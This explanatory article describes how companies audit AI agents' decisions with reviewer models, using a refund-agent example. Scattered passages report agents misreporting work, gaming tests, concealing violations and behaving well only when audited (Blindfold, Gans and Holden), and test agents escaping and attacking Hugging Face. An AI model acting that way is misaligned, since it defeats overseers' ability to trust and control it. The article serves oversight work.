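# Monitoring the decision quality of AI agents over time with reviewer models

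## What auditing an agent's decisions over time involves

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking a sequence of actions with tools, such as querying a database, sending a message, moving money, or editing a file. Companies leave agents to work unattended, and a busy agent makes far more decisions than anyone can read. Auditing those decisions over time means having a second AI model read the agent's log every day or week and judge the decisions in it, so that the people responsible can see whether the agent is getting better or worse.

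The method for auditing an agent's decisions is older than AI. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) uses much the same method to measure the accuracy of food-aid decisions. According to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*, state agencies review a sample of their own decisions about who qualifies and for how much, federal staff check a subsample of those reviews, and the department combines both sets of findings by regression into an error rate for each state. In an audit of an AI agent, a model does the first review. Using models to judge text, which the literature calls "LLM-as-judge", dates from about 2023. Li's *Who Drifted* (2026) cites a paper from that year by Zheng and colleagues for the technique.

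### Decisions, records and verdicts

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, checks the refund policy, then pays the money back, refuses, or asks for a photograph. That choice is a decision, meaning a point at which the agent commits to one course of action that someone could later judge right or wrong. The team chooses what counts as a single decision. It could count every tool call, but for refunds the natural unit is one customer's case.

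A decision record is the log of one decision: what the customer asked, what the agent saw, what it did and what came back. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* lists what an agent must export before Google's service can score it, including the messages in and out, the system instructions and the definitions of the available tools. What came back matters because the agent's own words don't establish whether its action succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. In its example, a booking agent says "Your flight has been booked", but the test is whether the database holds a reservation.

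The reviewer model is a second AI model that reads records of the agent's decisions after they are made. A verdict is its judgement of one decision, with a reason attached, and a flag is a verdict that the decision was bad. The main reason to use a model is the time human review would take. If a person needs three minutes per refund case, reviewing 10,000 cases a week takes 500 hours, or about twelve people working full time.

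### Release tests, live blocks and later review

Before release, a team runs the agent on cases the team has picked, and mostly knows the right answers. According to *AGENTOPS06-BP02 Evaluate and track ongoing agent performance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, evaluation before deployment shows that an agent is ready to ship, and evaluation afterwards shows that it still works. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, explains why passing the release test isn't enough. Controlled settings lack the variety of real use, and the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in real use.

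Microsoft offers scheduled runs on test datasets after an agent's release, alongside evaluation of sampled live traffic. Repeating a fixed test will show changes in the agent but not in what customers ask for, because the test cases stay the same.

A live block, unlike an audit, sits between the agent and the action, so it can stop a refund, for example, before the money leaves. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) uses "monitoring" for this kind of continuous, real-time detection and "auditing" for a mainly retrospective examination of past behaviour. Not everyone uses the terms this way, and Google's "online monitors" score logged runs afterwards. A live check has to be quick and run on everything, which makes cost a concern. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that Anthropic's real-time filters for model outputs once added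 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut that to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and saving the expensive analysis for whatever looked risky.

Later review allows time to use a stronger model, see what the tools returned and compare a thousand similar cases, but by then the refund has been paid. Srikumar and Nguyen also cite an internal Meta agent that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. A weekly review would have come too late to stop that. The refund shop probably needs both a block on any refund above some large sum and regular review to catch a gradual decline across ordinary cases, none of which looks alarming enough to block.

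### Why a working agent changes

An agent that passed its tests in spring can be worse by autumn, or better, for several quite different reasons:

- The provider releases a new version of the underlying model, and the agent now reads the same instructions differently.
- Somebody edits the prompt, perhaps to make replies shorter.
- A tool changes. The order database starts returning the dispatch date where it used to return the delivery date, and the agent misjudges the refund window.
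- The task mix shifts, meaning the proportions of different kinds of task in a period. Suppose the agent gets 4% of simple returns wrong and 20% of disputed ones. With three simple cases to every disputed one its error rate is 8%; with equal numbers it is 12%, though the agent is no worse at either.
- The rules change. If the shop cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14 and nobody tells the agent, yesterday's correct decision is today's mistake.

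In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before answering. On March 26, it shipped a caching change with a bug that kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning, so the agent continued with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. On April 16, it added a prompt instruction to keep replies short.

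Anthropic's own tests had shown before release that the lower reasoning effort slightly reduced intelligence, and the company accepted that in exchange for speed. Its checks missed the other two faults. Human and automated code review and several layers of tests failed to catch the caching bug. Weeks of internal testing missed the problem with the prompt edit, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop only when Anthropic ran a broader set. Since each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, the combined effect looked like vague, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish it from normal variation in user feedback. Regular review is meant for situations like this, although the episode doesn't prove that a reviewer model would have caught the problems sooner.

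### The cycle from record to repair

Regular review is a chain of seven steps, and each depends on what the step before it hands over.

1. *Record.* The software around the agent writes a decision record for every decision. This yields the log.
2. *Select.* The team chooses which records the reviewer model will read and draws a smaller set, with known probability, for people to judge.
3. *Judge.* The reviewer model produces verdicts. People who have not seen those verdicts label their own set, which gives the human-labelled sample.
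4. *Correct.* An analyst compares verdicts with human labels on the same decisions, works out how often the reviewer model errs in each direction, and turns the raw count of flags into an estimated error rate with a margin of uncertainty.
5. *Track.* The estimates become a time series. Beside it run outcome measures, which are counts of things that happen in the world after a decision, such as reversals and complaints. A rule fixed in advance sets off an alarm when quality has changed by more than chance explains.
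6. *Find the cause.* The alarm starts a search through recent changes to the agent, its work and the reviewer. One aid is an anchor set, a fixed set of human-labelled cases that the reviewer model judges again at intervals. If its verdicts on those cases move, the reviewer has changed.
7. *Act.* The team rolls back a prompt, mends a tool, rewrites a rule or repairs the reviewer, and logs the date of the change, since the next search for a cause will need it.

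The large cloud providers sell tools for parts of this work. Amazon's service became generally available on March 31, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026). It can score a percentage of live sessions continuously or run in batches, and AWS's *Evaluation types* lists "periodic quality audits" of production traffic from a chosen time window among its uses. Google's version samples logged runs, typically every ten minutes, scores them and writes the results to a dashboard. Microsoft's evaluates a sample of production traffic, and in June 2026 Microsoft (2026) previewed a feature that picks out the "most signal-rich interactions" for evaluation. Selecting cases this way helps find faults, but the selected cases don't represent the rest, so they are a poor basis for estimating an error rate.

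Correcting the evaluator's own mistakes gets less attention, and Google's loop has no step for dealing with them. AWS advises periodic human review to validate the automated scores. It also recommends tagging every deployment and model change so that a team can match a shift in quality to its cause. However, it gives no method for estimating the true error rate from the scores and human labels.

### The refund agent in numbers

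The refund agent makes 10,000 decisions a week, of which 800 are bad and 9,200 are sound. The true share of bad decisions, here 8%, is the error rate, which nobody at the shop can observe directly. Each week, the reviewer model reads all 10,000 records, and people label 200 of them.

Sensitivity and specificity measure the reviewer model's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of bad decisions that it flags. Here it is 0.70, so the model flags 560 of the 800 bad decisions and misses 240. Specificity is the share of sound decisions that it passes. Here it is 0.95, so the model wrongly flags 5% of the 9,200 sound decisions, or 460. It therefore flags 1,020 decisions that week, of which 55% are bad. The flag rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the model flags, is 10.2%. A manager who takes this for the error rate, which is 8%, overstates it by more than a quarter.

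In general:

flag rate = sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)

The same thing in a more useful form is

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + J × error rate

where J, known as Youden's J, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Here J is 0.65, and the sum is 5% + 0.65 × 8% = 10.2%. The 5% is a floor: a flawless agent would still collect flags on one decision in twenty. J sets how strongly the flag rate responds to the agent. When the error rate climbs by one percentage point, the flag rate climbs by 0.65 of a point. A reviewer that cannot tell bad from sound has a J of zero, and its flag rate stays put whatever the agent does.

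A reviewer model can have a high rate of agreement with human ratings even if it catches no defects. In the refund example, the reviewer is right on 9,300 of 10,000 decisions, or 93%, but a reviewer that passed everything without reading it would be right on 92%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of one deployed food-ordering agent, states that reports on model judges almost always give a single agreement figure rather than sensitivity and specificity. The study instead counted how many real defects the agent's built-in judge caught.

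### One dashboard, two readings

So far the reviewer's error rates have stood still. As long as they do, the flag rate is wrong about the level but right about the direction, and a rising line means a worse agent. The trouble is that the reviewer is also a model, with its own versions and its own prompt. Suppose that one Monday the flag rate has jumped. Here are two weeks that could have produced the jump, next to an ordinary one:

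| Week | Bad decisions | Bad ones flagged | Sound ones flagged | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 560 | 460 | 10.2% |
| Agent worse (error rate 12%) | 1,200 | 840 | 440 | 12.8% |
| Reviewer harsher (specificity 0.92) | 800 | 560 | 736 | 13.0% |

In the middle row, the agent makes 50% more bad decisions. In the bottom row, the agent has not changed, but the reviewer model now flags 8% of sound decisions instead of 5%. The dashboard figures for these two rows differ by 0.2 points. Li points out that a team that guesses wrong about the cause will either roll back a healthy product or dismiss a real decline as "just the judge".

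The flag rate responds more to changes in the reviewer's specificity than to changes in the agent's error rate. A one-point drop in specificity raises the flag rate by 0.92 points, while a one-point rise in the error rate raises it by 0.65 points. Changes in the two can also cancel out. If the error rate rises by half, to 12%, in the same week that specificity improves to 0.98, the flag rate stays at 10.2% and the dashboard shows no change.

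Li tested how much scores shift when the reviewer changes by having different judges score the same 1,498 assistant responses. Replacing Google's gemini-3.1-pro with gemini-3.5-flash raised four of the five average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the original model but giving it a stricter prompt lowered four of the five by 0.04 to 0.15. On a second dataset, of summaries, the stricter prompt lowered every score by 0.10 to 0.23. This is a single-author preprint about graded text rather than agents' decisions, so the sizes may not carry over to refunds, but a three-point drop in specificity from a change in the reviewer alone seems plausible.

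The 200 human labels help answer the question because they don't pass through the reviewer model. A random sample of 200 decisions should contain about 16 bad ones in an ordinary week and about 24 if the error rate has reached 12%. But that count typically varies by about four in either direction by chance, so a single week's labels are suggestive at best. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift and the lack of reliable correct answers to check against among the barriers that practitioners face.

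In human quality audits too, the reported error rate can fall without decisions becoming more accurate. The US food-aid programme, SNAP, reported an error rate of 3.2% for fiscal year 2013, the lowest in its history. In *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate* (2015), the USDA Office of Inspector General noted that the agency running the programme had raised the smallest error it counted from $25 to $50 in 2012, which helped to lower the rate. The inspectors also found that states, which could earn bonuses for low rates and face penalties for high ones, had used consultants and review committees to reduce the errors they reported. They concluded that the process understated the true rate. The agency disputed parts of this, objecting that the inspectors had looked at only 80 of 8,936 cases in one group and 60 of 3,167 in another. The inspectors replied that they had picked the cases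 at random.

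## Recording decisions and choosing which to review

A reviewer model can review a decision only if there is a record of it. It reads the refund agent's decisions up to a week late, when the order's status may have changed and the shop may have rewritten its policy. By then, information missing from the record usually can't be recovered.

### What a record must hold

To judge a refund, a later reader needs:

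- the customer's request, with any photographs, as it arrived;
- the agent's authority in that case, such as a limit of $200 without a manager's approval;
- the order data and policy text that the agent had at that moment;
- each tool call, with the values the agent sent and the result that came back;
- the reasons the agent gave;
- the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy then in use.

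*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a similar list for developers, which also includes the plans the agent considered and rejected.

A log can easily omit what the agent was authorised to do, because the software runs without that record. Fortune (2026) describes a shopping agent whose user has told it to search but not buy. The agent may still hold an access token that permits a purchase, and the retailer completes the sale because the token is valid. Similarly, a successful payment in the refund log proves that the agent's login worked, but not that the agent was allowed to pay. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) tested automatic detection of policy violations and found that the detector could have caught most of the violations it missed if the agents had logged what the user authorised and within what limits.

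The record should contain a copy of the order data, because a link would show the data as it stands at the time of review. Suppose the database gave a delivery date of March 3, and the agent refused a claim made on April 5 as outside the 30-day window. A week later, the courier corrects the date to March 9. The refusal now looks like the agent's mistake to a reviewer who checks the live database, but the copy shows that the agent applied the rule correctly to a wrong date. The customer is still owed the money, but the courier's data is what needs fixing.

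The agent's reasons help a reader find where a decision went wrong, but they are weaker evidence of why it happened. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that agents can give reasoning that doesn't reflect what drove their actions and can write reports that conceal failures.

Every record should include version stamps that show which software and which rules applied, such as whether the refund window was 30 days or 14. The date of the decision won't always identify the version. The changes behind the Claude Code complaints reached different groups of users on different schedules, so two decisions made in the same minute could have come from different versions. The fields that Google Cloud requires for its monitoring don't include a version number for the model or the company's policies, so a team has to add those itself.

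### One reply, one decision or a whole task

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) points out that audits of AI have no standard unit of analysis. The choice of unit changes the measured error rate. Suppose every refund case takes five replies and every bad case contains exactly one bad reply. If 8% of cases are bad, then only 1.6% of replies are bad.

Judging single replies shows where the agent misstated something, but not whether it did the right thing. For example, a refusal may be polite and look accurate but be based on another customer's order. Judging the decision together with the lookups behind it would catch that error. It could still miss an agent that asks for a photograph, then a better photograph, then a receipt, until the customer gives up, because each request looks reasonable on its own.

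Judging the whole task, from first complaint to final settlement, shows when a customer was repeatedly put off but hides errors that the agent later reverses. If the agent wrongly refuses to pay on Monday and pays on Wednesday after the customer protests, the task ends correctly and Monday's error isn't counted. When several agents share a task, someone has to assemble the record before it can be judged. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that the planning behind a decision is spread over several agents' contexts, so no single log holds the whole chain of reasoning.

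A sensible compromise is to log each step and give every step in a case the same case number. The team can then group the steps into whatever unit it wants to judge, and look at smaller units when it needs to find a fault.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

If an agent writes its own log and leaves out a refund, the log will be identical to one from a week in which that refund never happened, so a reviewer cannot detect the omission by reading the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that when two possible histories leave identical records, no sound rule that uses only those records can decide between them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence,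 which a log written only by the agent does not provide.

The remedy is a second source that the agent doesn't write. If the payment company's statement shows 6,412 refunds and the log has 6,411, the shop knows that a record is missing. Agents often record approvals themselves too, according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Proof that a manager approved a large refund should instead come from the system where the manager logged in. Legal Reader's *Before a Legal AI Agent Files Anything, Require an Action Receipt* similarly advises law firms that the system that accepts an action should issue the receipt. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) applies this principle to testing by taking snapshots of the environment before and after each run and ignoring the agents' self-reports.

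The log also needs protection. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a design in which agents can send events to an isolated store but can't read or change what is already there. A hash chain can also make changes detectable. Each record carries a short fingerprint computed from the record before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The chain won't reveal that a record was never written, so the payment statement is still necessary.

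Most gaps in the log of an agent that handles kettles will probably come from crashes and time-outs. But crashes may well cluster in long, difficult cases, where errors are also more likely, so even accidental gaps can make the agent look better than it is. There is also some evidence that agents misreport their work. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested coding agents that had to pass tests while following a specification, and some cheated by writing code that handled the test cases specially. The study found that 22% of reports described rule-breaking code as compliant, and that 33% of solutions disguised the special case as a general rule.

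### Drawing cases the agent cannot foresee

If the shop always reviewed the first 500 cases on Monday, its results would cover only Monday mornings. If an agent can tell which decisions will be reviewed, it could make the results actively misleading by behaving well only on those. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) simulated the extreme case, in which an artificial agent knew in advance which runs the auditor would check. The agent attempted a violation in 79.2% of runs, but the audit's estimate was zero.

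The effect was smaller with a real model. Zhu and colleagues planted instructions telling gpt-4.1-mini to misbehave unless it saw an audit notice. It broke the rule in about 15% of runs with the notice and 22% without it. They did not establish that a model would do this without such instructions.

Drawing the sample after the agent has acted prevents this leak, and a weekly review of finished refunds already works this way. An ordinary random-number generator should pick the sample, rather than the agent. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) studied agents told to send about 1% of customer requests to human review at random. As its title indicates, agents that work from shared or structured inputs are a poor source of randomness.

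In their 2026 working paper, *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?*, the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden model how random audits affect an agent that can hide what it did. As Market Business News describes the model, a provider sets the agent's objective and chooses when to inspect. The agent either keeps to what it is authorised to do or breaks the rules, and if it breaks them it can put effort into concealment. More inspection deters some violations, but it gives agents that still violate a stronger incentive to hide. A falling detection rate among those agents may therefore mean only that they are hiding their violations better.

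In Gans and Holden's model, occasional random audits can deter every type of agent if evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn before acting whether an audit is coming, and the provider can build a large enough penalty into the agent's objective. As with an ordinary fine, if the auditor checks one decision in a hundred, the penalty has to be more than a hundred times the gain from a violation. If concealment halves the chance that a check finds anything, the penalty has to double. If the agent can easily erase all the evidence, no penalty is large enough. Gans and Holden also consider a task that can't be completed. If only completion earns credit, the agent can gain more from a forbidden shortcut than from stopping, so they discuss giving credit for a safe stop.

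These results come from a formal model, and nobody has measured them in a working company. They also depend on an agent that responds to penalties. Auditing the refund agent deters bad refunds only if the findings feed back into the agent's training or instructions. Most bad refunds are probably plain mistakes, and for those, the reason to choose refunds at random is to get a representative sample.

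### Which decisions the reviewer model reads

The refund shop's reviewer model reads everything, so there is no sampling error, though the reviewer can still make mistakes. The Daily Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill* reports that Oath CPAs, an AI-focused financial audit firm, also tests all of a client's transactions instead of a sample, though the claim comes from an executive of the firm. Reviewing everything gets more expensive with busier agents. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* calls reading every event with a model impractical when one agent can produce dozens of records in seconds and hundreds of agents run at once. Its design first applies fixed rules, which take little compute, and sends the model only the events they flag.

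Suppose the shop can afford 1,000 reviews a week, and assume for now that the reviewer makes no errors. In a simple random sample, every decision has a one-in-ten chance of review. The sample should contain about 80 bad decisions, and the estimated error rate will be within about 1.6 percentage points of the true rate in 19 weeks out of 20. However, the sample will include only about 50 of the week's 500 high-value refunds, where mistakes cost the most.

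A stratified sample divides the decisions into groups and draws a set number from each. The groups must rest on something the team knows before the verdict, such as the size of the refund. Tempest-Walters, for example, sorts cases into high, medium and low consequence on a scale fixed before data collection. The shop can then draw more heavily from the costly group. Here it reviews every high-value decision and 500 of the rest:

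| Group | Decisions | Reviewed | Bad ones found | Decisions each review represents | Estimated bad decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-value | 500 | 500 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Other | 9,500 | 500 | 39 | 19 | 741 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 99 | | 801 |

The raw share of bad decisions in the sample is 99 in 1,000, or 9.9%. This overestimates the rate for the whole week, because high-value refunds make up half the sample but only a twentieth of the week's work. The weighted estimate is (60 + 39 × 19) / 10,000 = 8.0%.

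In general, the team can estimate the share of bad decisions by weighting each reviewed decision by one divided by its probability of selection, adding up the weights of the bad ones, and dividing by the total number of decisions. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, from a 1952 paper. It works only if the team logs the selection probabilities and gives every decision some chance of review. If the shop never reviews refunds under $5, the estimate will miss any bad decisions among them.

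Concentrating reviews on costly decisions makes the estimate of the overall error rate less precise. The shop now knows exactly how many high-value refunds went wrong, but its estimate for the other 9,500 is based on 500 reviews, and each bad refund found in those reviews raises the overall estimate by 0.19 percentage points. The margin of error on the overall rate widens from about 1.6 points to about 2.2.

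Reviewing only the cases that customers complain about takes little work and finds real faults, but it can't give an error rate. Suppose that 400 of the week's 800 bad decisions are wrongful refusals and 400 are wrongful payments. Half of the wrongly refused customers complain, as do 300 whom the agent rightly refused. None of the wrongly paid customers complain. The reviewer reads 500 complaints and finds 200 bad decisions, which is 40% of the complaints and 2% of the week's decisions, while the true error rate is 8%. If the shop then moves its complaint form to a less visible page and complaints halve, the 2% falls to 1% even though the agent's decisions are no better.

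Other targeted searches have the same limitation. Anthropic advised caution about the rough frequencies it gave for misbehaviour in its models, because the search was "deliberately aimed at finding interesting failures". The shop can still use complaints to estimate a rate if it treats them as a separate group. It reviews all 500 complaints, which include 200 bad decisions, and a random 500 of the remaining 9,500 decisions, which should include about 32 of the 600 bad ones there. The 32 is multiplied by 19 because the shop sampled one in 19 of those decisions, so the estimate is (200 + 32 × 19) / 10,000, or about 8.1%.

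### Sample sizes for rare errors

Some errors are too rare to appear reliably in a sample of this size. Suppose that one in a thousand of the shop's decisions sends a refund to the wrong person's account. The chance that *n* random reviews include at least one such case is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is 18% for 200 reviews and reaches 95% at about 3,000. These figures again assume that the reviewer recognises the error whenever it reads one. A reviewer that catches 70% of cases would need nearly 4,300 reviews for the same 95% chance of catching one.

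Even 3,000 reviews would contain only about three such errors on average, too few to show whether the problem was growing. For errors this rare, searching the whole log with a specific rule makes more sense, such as one that flags any refund sent to a different account from the one that paid.

### How often to review, and what it costs

The review interval sets a minimum delay before anyone notices a problem. If a fault can begin at any point in the week, the next weekly review comes three and a half days later on average, and seven at worst. A rise in the refund agent's error rate from 8% to 12% means 400 extra bad decisions a week, so the agent will typically have made about 200 of them before the review starts. A daily review cuts that to about 29. But a single day has only about 1,400 decisions, so its error rate varies more by chance, and a modest increase may take several days to detect.

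A log shortens the delay only if someone reads it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Mondaq's *OpenAI's Second Agent Incident Expands The Conversation* dates the escape to around July 9 and the attack to July 11–13. OpenAI's staff found the evidence in their own system logs on the weekend of July 18.

Reading every record is cheap for the refund shop. Model providers charge by the token, which is a fragment of a word. If each record is 10,000 tokens long and the reviewer costs $2 per million tokens, reading all 10,000 records costs $200 a week, whether the shop does it daily or in one batch. The text takes up roughly 400 megabytes a week. If every customer attached a three-megabyte photograph, the photographs would add 30 gigabytes, and Google Cloud recommends keeping such files in separate storage.

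Google Cloud also lets a team limit its spending with a sampling percentage and a cap on the number of records per run. The cap can distort the sample. If the monitor takes at most 50 records every ten minutes, a decision made in a busy period is less likely to be reviewed than one made in a quiet period. If the agent does worse when it is busy, the unweighted rate will make it look better than it is. The same weighting as before corrects this, provided the team logs how many records were waiting at each run.

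Keeping records also creates a privacy risk, since refund cases contain names, addresses and payment details. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* acknowledges that stronger evidence requires keeping more records for longer, and suggests limiting tamper-proofing to the records that an audit depends on. But if the shop discards everything after 30 days, it can't have a new reviewer model judge last spring's decisions again to see whether the old reviewer was too lenient.

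## How a reviewer model judges a decision

The reviewer model judges each refund case from the shop's complete record of it. If the model is told only to judge whether the agent did well, it may apply different standards to different cases. If it follows a fixed procedure, the shop can compare this week's verdicts with last week's, and anyone who disputes a verdict can find the step where it went wrong.

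### One refund, step by step

On June 5, a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked, attaches a photograph and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order and the policy, then refuses. Its closing note reads "Delivery date checked; claim made after 34 days, outside the 30-day window."

The reviewer starts by restating the task and the agent's authority, using the original request and the shop's rules. The customer wants a $60 refund for a damaged item. The shop gives refunds for damage if the customer reports it with a photograph within 30 days of delivery, and the agent may pay up to $200 without a manager's approval.

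It then collects the facts from the tool results. The order lookup returned a dispatch date of May 2 and a delivery date of May 9. The customer claimed 27 days after delivery, and the agent had counted from the wrong date. The refusal would look correct to anyone who read only the closing note. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar false report by a coding agent, which said that a check of a live outside service had passed. The execution records showed no live request, because the software had reused a stored response.

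With the facts in hand, the reviewer tests each criterion separately:

| Criterion | Result | Evidence in the record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stayed within its authority | Pass | It can decide claims up to $200 |
| It looked up what it needed | Pass | Order and policy lookups |
| It read the facts correctly | Fail | Delivery was on May 9; the agent counted from May 2 |
| It applied the policy correctly to those facts | Pass | 34 days would exceed the limit of 30 |
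| It told the customer the truth | Fail | The reply gives 34 days since delivery |

Next, the reviewer compares the decision with the other actions available. The agent could have paid, asked for another photograph or passed the case to a manager, and the policy called for payment. This comparison matters more in less clear cases. Asking for a second photograph when the first is sharp breaks no rule, but it is still worse than paying. But the reviewer shouldn't fault an agent that has no phone for not phoning the courier.

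The reviewer gives the verdict "bad", a one-sentence reason and the numbers of the log entries that support it, so that a person can check it quickly. The reviewer also needs an "uncertain" option for records that are too incomplete to judge, perhaps because the photograph failed to save. besthub.dev's *Decoding Anthropic’s Agent Evaluation Methodology*, a summary of Anthropic's advice, recommends a similar "Unknown" answer to reduce invented findings. The shop should count "uncertain" verdicts separately. If 300 of the 10,000 verdicts move from "sound" to "uncertain", the flag rate is 10.2% if the shop treats them as passes and 13.2% if it treats them as flags.

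It is probably best not to ask a reviewer model for advice in the same prompt that asks it to judge a decision. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model asked both to diagnose and to advise has an incentive to find a problem. In one of the paper's examples, an advisor model reviewed a coding agent's successful run and told the agent to edit a file that didn't exist, and the rerun failed. The paper's own system detects trouble with fixed rules and calls the advisor only when a rule fires. With DeepSeek-V3 as the coding agent, this system solved 34.1% of tasks, compared with 28.8% when the advisor stepped in every five steps. The timing of the advice also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating diagnosis from advice.

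### What to hide from the reviewer

Suppose the agent pays a claim based on a clear photograph, and a month later the shop learns that the customer copied the picture from the internet. The payment lost money, but the decision was sound given what the agent knew. Suppose the agent then pays another customer without opening the photograph or the order, and the claim turns out to be genuine. That decision was careless, though it did no harm. A reviewer that knows both outcomes may wrongly fault the first decision and approve the second.

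*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists among the biases of model judges a tendency to ignore faulty reasoning when the final result is right. In its example, an answer correctly states that 3.8 is larger than 3.11 but gives the wrong reason, that 3.8 has fewer digits.

Refused customers are the ones who complain, so a reviewer that could see complaints would probably also judge refusals more harshly than payments. The shop should therefore end the record that the reviewer sees at the moment of decision. This also keeps the verdicts independent of the outcomes that the shop will later check them against.

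However, the reviewer's record should also include information the agent could easily have found, such as order data it never retrieved. Otherwise the reviewer can't identify mistakes the agent made because it didn't open the order.

The reviewer should not see earlier verdicts either. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines how a visible earlier score affects a judge's later one. The study tried step-by-step reasoning and an explicit warning on one combination of model and task, and neither reduced the effect. Other cases can also affect a verdict. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites Temkit's study of 12 models, in which the positive or negative slant of earlier conversation turns shifted later judgements of the same item. Reviewing each refund in a fresh session is therefore safer.

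### Choosing the form of review

A pass-or-fail verdict suits this kind of monitoring because the error rate, sensitivity and specificity all depend on counting bad decisions. A scale from 1 to 5 can separate slight faults from serious ones, but models use the numbers differently. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model score and rank all the answers. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. An average score of 3.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how that model scores. The shop can record severity in a separate field, such as the amount of money at stake.

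A broad question such as "Was this the right decision?" can catch faults that nobody anticipated, but the answer doesn't show which standard the reviewer model applied. According to besthub.dev's summary, judging one dimension at a time gives more stable results. It can also show where an agent is weak. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated customer complaints and scored how they treated the customer, how they ran the process and whether the remedy was fair. GPT-5 scored 18.9% higher on the remedy than on its treatment of the customer, a gap that a single score would have hidden.

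However, false alarms from narrow criteria add up. If each of five criteria independently fails 1% of sound decisions, and one failure is enough for a flag, the reviewer flags 4.9% of sound decisions, about as many as the refund reviewer does. Some criteria don't need a model. A line of code can check whether a payment exceeded $200 and will give the same answer every time. A final, open question about anything else that went wrong can cover problems the list omits.

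Reading the log takes fewer resources than giving the reviewer tools to query the shop's systems. Querying can confirm that a refund reached the customer's account, but the reviewer should still judge the agent's choice on the stored copy of the data. Even with access to the facts, a judge can reach the wrong verdict. In a database test in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly and scored the run 0.99. When the judge was given a false pre-screening note, which it treated as expert opinion, it confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the run 0.70 and failed it.

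Having the reviewer read every record three times would raise the shop's weekly bill from $200 to $600. If the verdict changes between identical readings, the case is close or the prompt is unclear, and a person should look at it. But repetition can't remove an error that the model makes every time. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) asked models from four open-weight families to choose between two answers, showing each pair in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the choice in 55.4% of cases. Random variation alone would reverse at most half, so position was influencing the judges. Repeating the question in the same order would have reproduced the bias. A second reading of a refund should therefore change something irrelevant, such as the order of the available actions in the prompt.

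### Does organising the evidence help?

Sun and colleagues tested whether models review agents' work better when software first organises the evidence. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 software-engineering cases. For one set, they deleted requirements from a task document, and the reviewing model had to find behaviour in the code that the document no longer covered. For another, they altered five behaviours in each codebase so that the existing tests still passed but the code no longer did what the document specified. The third set, which is the closest to a refund log, comes from real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. They cut each log off before the objection, and the model had to identify the decision that the user should have checked.

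Their method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, needs no extra training and adds no model calls. Ordinary software splits a session log into numbered pieces of evidence and groups them by what the user asked, what the agent did and what it reported back. It then sorts the groups by task, and the reviewer model uses the sorted evidence to judge the decision. In the kettle case, the customer's request, the two dates and the refusal would appear together, each marked with its place in the log.

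All eight models that Sun and colleagues tested got better at locating the altered code, by 0.05 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gains on real sessions were smaller. Depending on the model, at least one correct piece of evidence was cited in 34% to 55% of cases with the plain log and 37% to 61% with organised evidence. Seven of the eight also described the decision more accurately, though other models did the scoring. Long logs remained harder. For three of the models, the average share of cases with a correct citation fell from 67% for the shortest third of plain logs to 42% for the longest, and organising the evidence recovered 11 points of that drop.

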